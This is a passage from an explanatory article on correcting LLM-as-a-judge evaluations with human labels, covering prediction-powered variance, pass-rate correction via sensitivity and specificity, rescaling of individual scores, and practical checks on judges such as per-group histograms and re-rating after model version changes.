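*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves for yes-or-no labels that this estimate has no bias, however many or few items people label. With N items rated only by the judge and m rated by both, its variance is

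Var(J) / N + Var(J − H) / m.

Collecting more ratings from the judge shrinks only the first term. The second term depends on the number of human labels and on how much the judge's errors vary from item to item.

The correction can separate systems X and Y, which rescaling could not do. The judge that gives only 4s has an average error of −0.5 on X and −0.1 on Y, so the corrected means are 4.5 and 4.1. This requires human labels for answers from both systems and a separate average error for each. A single average error of −0.3 from a mixed sample would raise both means to 4.3 and leave the systems tied.

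J never changes in this example, so all the information comes from the human labels. Var(J − H) equals Var(H), and the estimate is exactly as uncertain as one that ignores the judge. The histogram judge makes the estimate more uncertain. For system X, the human ratings have a variance of 0.25 and the judge's random ratings have a variance of 0.21, so Var(J − H) is 0.46, almost twice the variance of the human labels alone.

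A refinement prevents this by multiplying the judge's ratings by a weight that the software estimates from the data. The weight is close to 0 for a useless judge. With the best possible weight and unlimited ratings from the judge, the variance of the estimated average is (1 − r²) Var(H) / m, where r is the correlation between judge and human ratings. If r is 0.5, 100 human labels give the same precision as about 133 would without the judge. If r is 0.8, they give the same precision as about 278. Adding random spread to the judge's ratings lowers this correlation, which makes the judge less useful for estimating an average.

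Uncorrected ratings can make two equal systems look different if the judge favours one of them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) tested this in about 3.7 million simulated comparisons between equal systems. Ordinary tests on the judge's scores often gave false positives, but nine corrected tests kept them at the intended rate. The paper's software requires at least 15 human labels, because earlier work had found that the correction can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few of them. Even with 15 labels, the result may be too imprecise to use.

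Lin found that adding the models' ratings to labels for 40 participants narrowed the 95 per cent interval for the depression rate only slightly, from 27 to 25 percentage points.

The method can also correct measures other than averages. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses human labels on single documents to correct estimates of the quality of whole lists of search results.

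Pass rates allow another correction, which Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. A human-labelled sample gives the judge's sensitivity, the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity, the share of bad answers it fails. If p is the judge's pass rate,

true pass rate = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 80 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent, and passes 45 per cent of answers. The corrected pass rate is 0.35 / 0.70, or 50 per cent. If the judge is close to guessing, the denominator is close to zero and the corrected rate is extremely uncertain.

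This correction has an advantage over subtracting the judge's average error when the share of good answers differs between the labelled sample and the new answers. Suppose half of the labelled answers are good, but only 20 per cent of the new ones are. The same judge would pass 24 per cent of the new answers. Subtracting its average error on the labelled sample gives 29 per cent, while the formula gives the correct 20 per cent. The formula works only if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same for both sets, and they may not be if the new answers are harder to judge.

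None of these methods corrects the label of a particular item. Developers who need better individual scores can fit a line that converts the judge's ratings to human ones, but this removes only part of the error. For Sunkavalli's judges, adding a constant estimated from ten essays reduced the typical error from 191 to 167 points. Using 100 essays reduced it to 160, and replacing the constant with a fitted line reduced it to 154. Quantile matching had worked well on other datasets, but here it left an error of 178 points, worse than adding a constant. The remaining errors are mostly disagreements about which essays are better, which rescaling cannot resolve.

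### Choosing and checking a judge

A developer should first identify the decision the labels will support, then draw a random sample of the items that decision concerns. If the decision is between two systems, the sample needs enough answers from each. About 100 to 200 items are usually enough to estimate a judge's average error and a simple adjustment, but rare scores may need more. At least two people should rate each item independently. If the criteria leave room for interpretation, the raters should mark every score they would accept.

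The ratings of each system or group of people need their own histogram next to the human one, because a pooled histogram can look right even when every group's histogram is wrong. If the judge will choose between responses to the same prompt, the share of tied pairs within prompts is more informative than either kind of histogram. If score probabilities are available, averaging them over all items helps locate the cause of a collapse. When the average distribution is broad but the most probable scores fall on only a few points, expected scores or comparisons may recover lost distinctions. When the average distribution is also narrow, the developer has to change the prompt, the scale or the model.

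A table of human scores against judge scores shows where the errors occur. The average human rating for each judge score shows how to adjust that score. For each human score, the report should give the number of items, the average error and the share of exact matches. If there is a pass mark, the report should also give the shares of items that wrongly pass and wrongly fail.

Grouping a judge's errors by human score makes any imperfect judge look compressed, but a second human rating solves this. Sunkavalli grouped essays by one rater's score and measured the judges' errors against the other rater's score. Compression remained on two of four sets of English essays, disappeared on the third and reversed on the fourth. Without this check, a developer might stretch a judge's scores when they were not compressed.

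The constant judge and the histogram judge are useful baselines, and both take seconds to simulate from the human ratings. If a real judge barely beats the constant judge on accuracy, or the histogram judge on distribution match, that score isn't evidence that the judge can tell the items apart.

The form of the question should follow from the decision:

- Yes-or-no criteria suit a single pass mark, particularly when the criterion is something a reader can check, such as whether a summary contains a claim that its source does not support. People can label such criteria quickly, and sensitivity and specificity then correct the pass rate. They are a poor choice for ranking, because every item that passes gets the same label.
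- Comparisons suit a choice between a few responses to the same prompt, especially when direct ratings produce many ties, but not large sets or absolute standards.
- Expected scores suit rankings of many items and averages over them, provided the judge's probabilities are accessible and not almost all on one score. An absolute threshold still needs human ratings to fix its position.
- Sampled scores are useful only when the goal is a realistic distribution for a whole population and nobody will use the individual labels.

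The developer should then keep the model, prompt, scale and scoring method fixed, since even small changes to a scale's wording can shift the ratings. When a provider replaces the model, the developer should have the new version rate some of the old items again. Otherwise a school could mistake a version change for a change in its students' writing. In Sunkavalli's audit, version changes shifted scores by up to 13 per cent of the scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86 per cent of the time. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.
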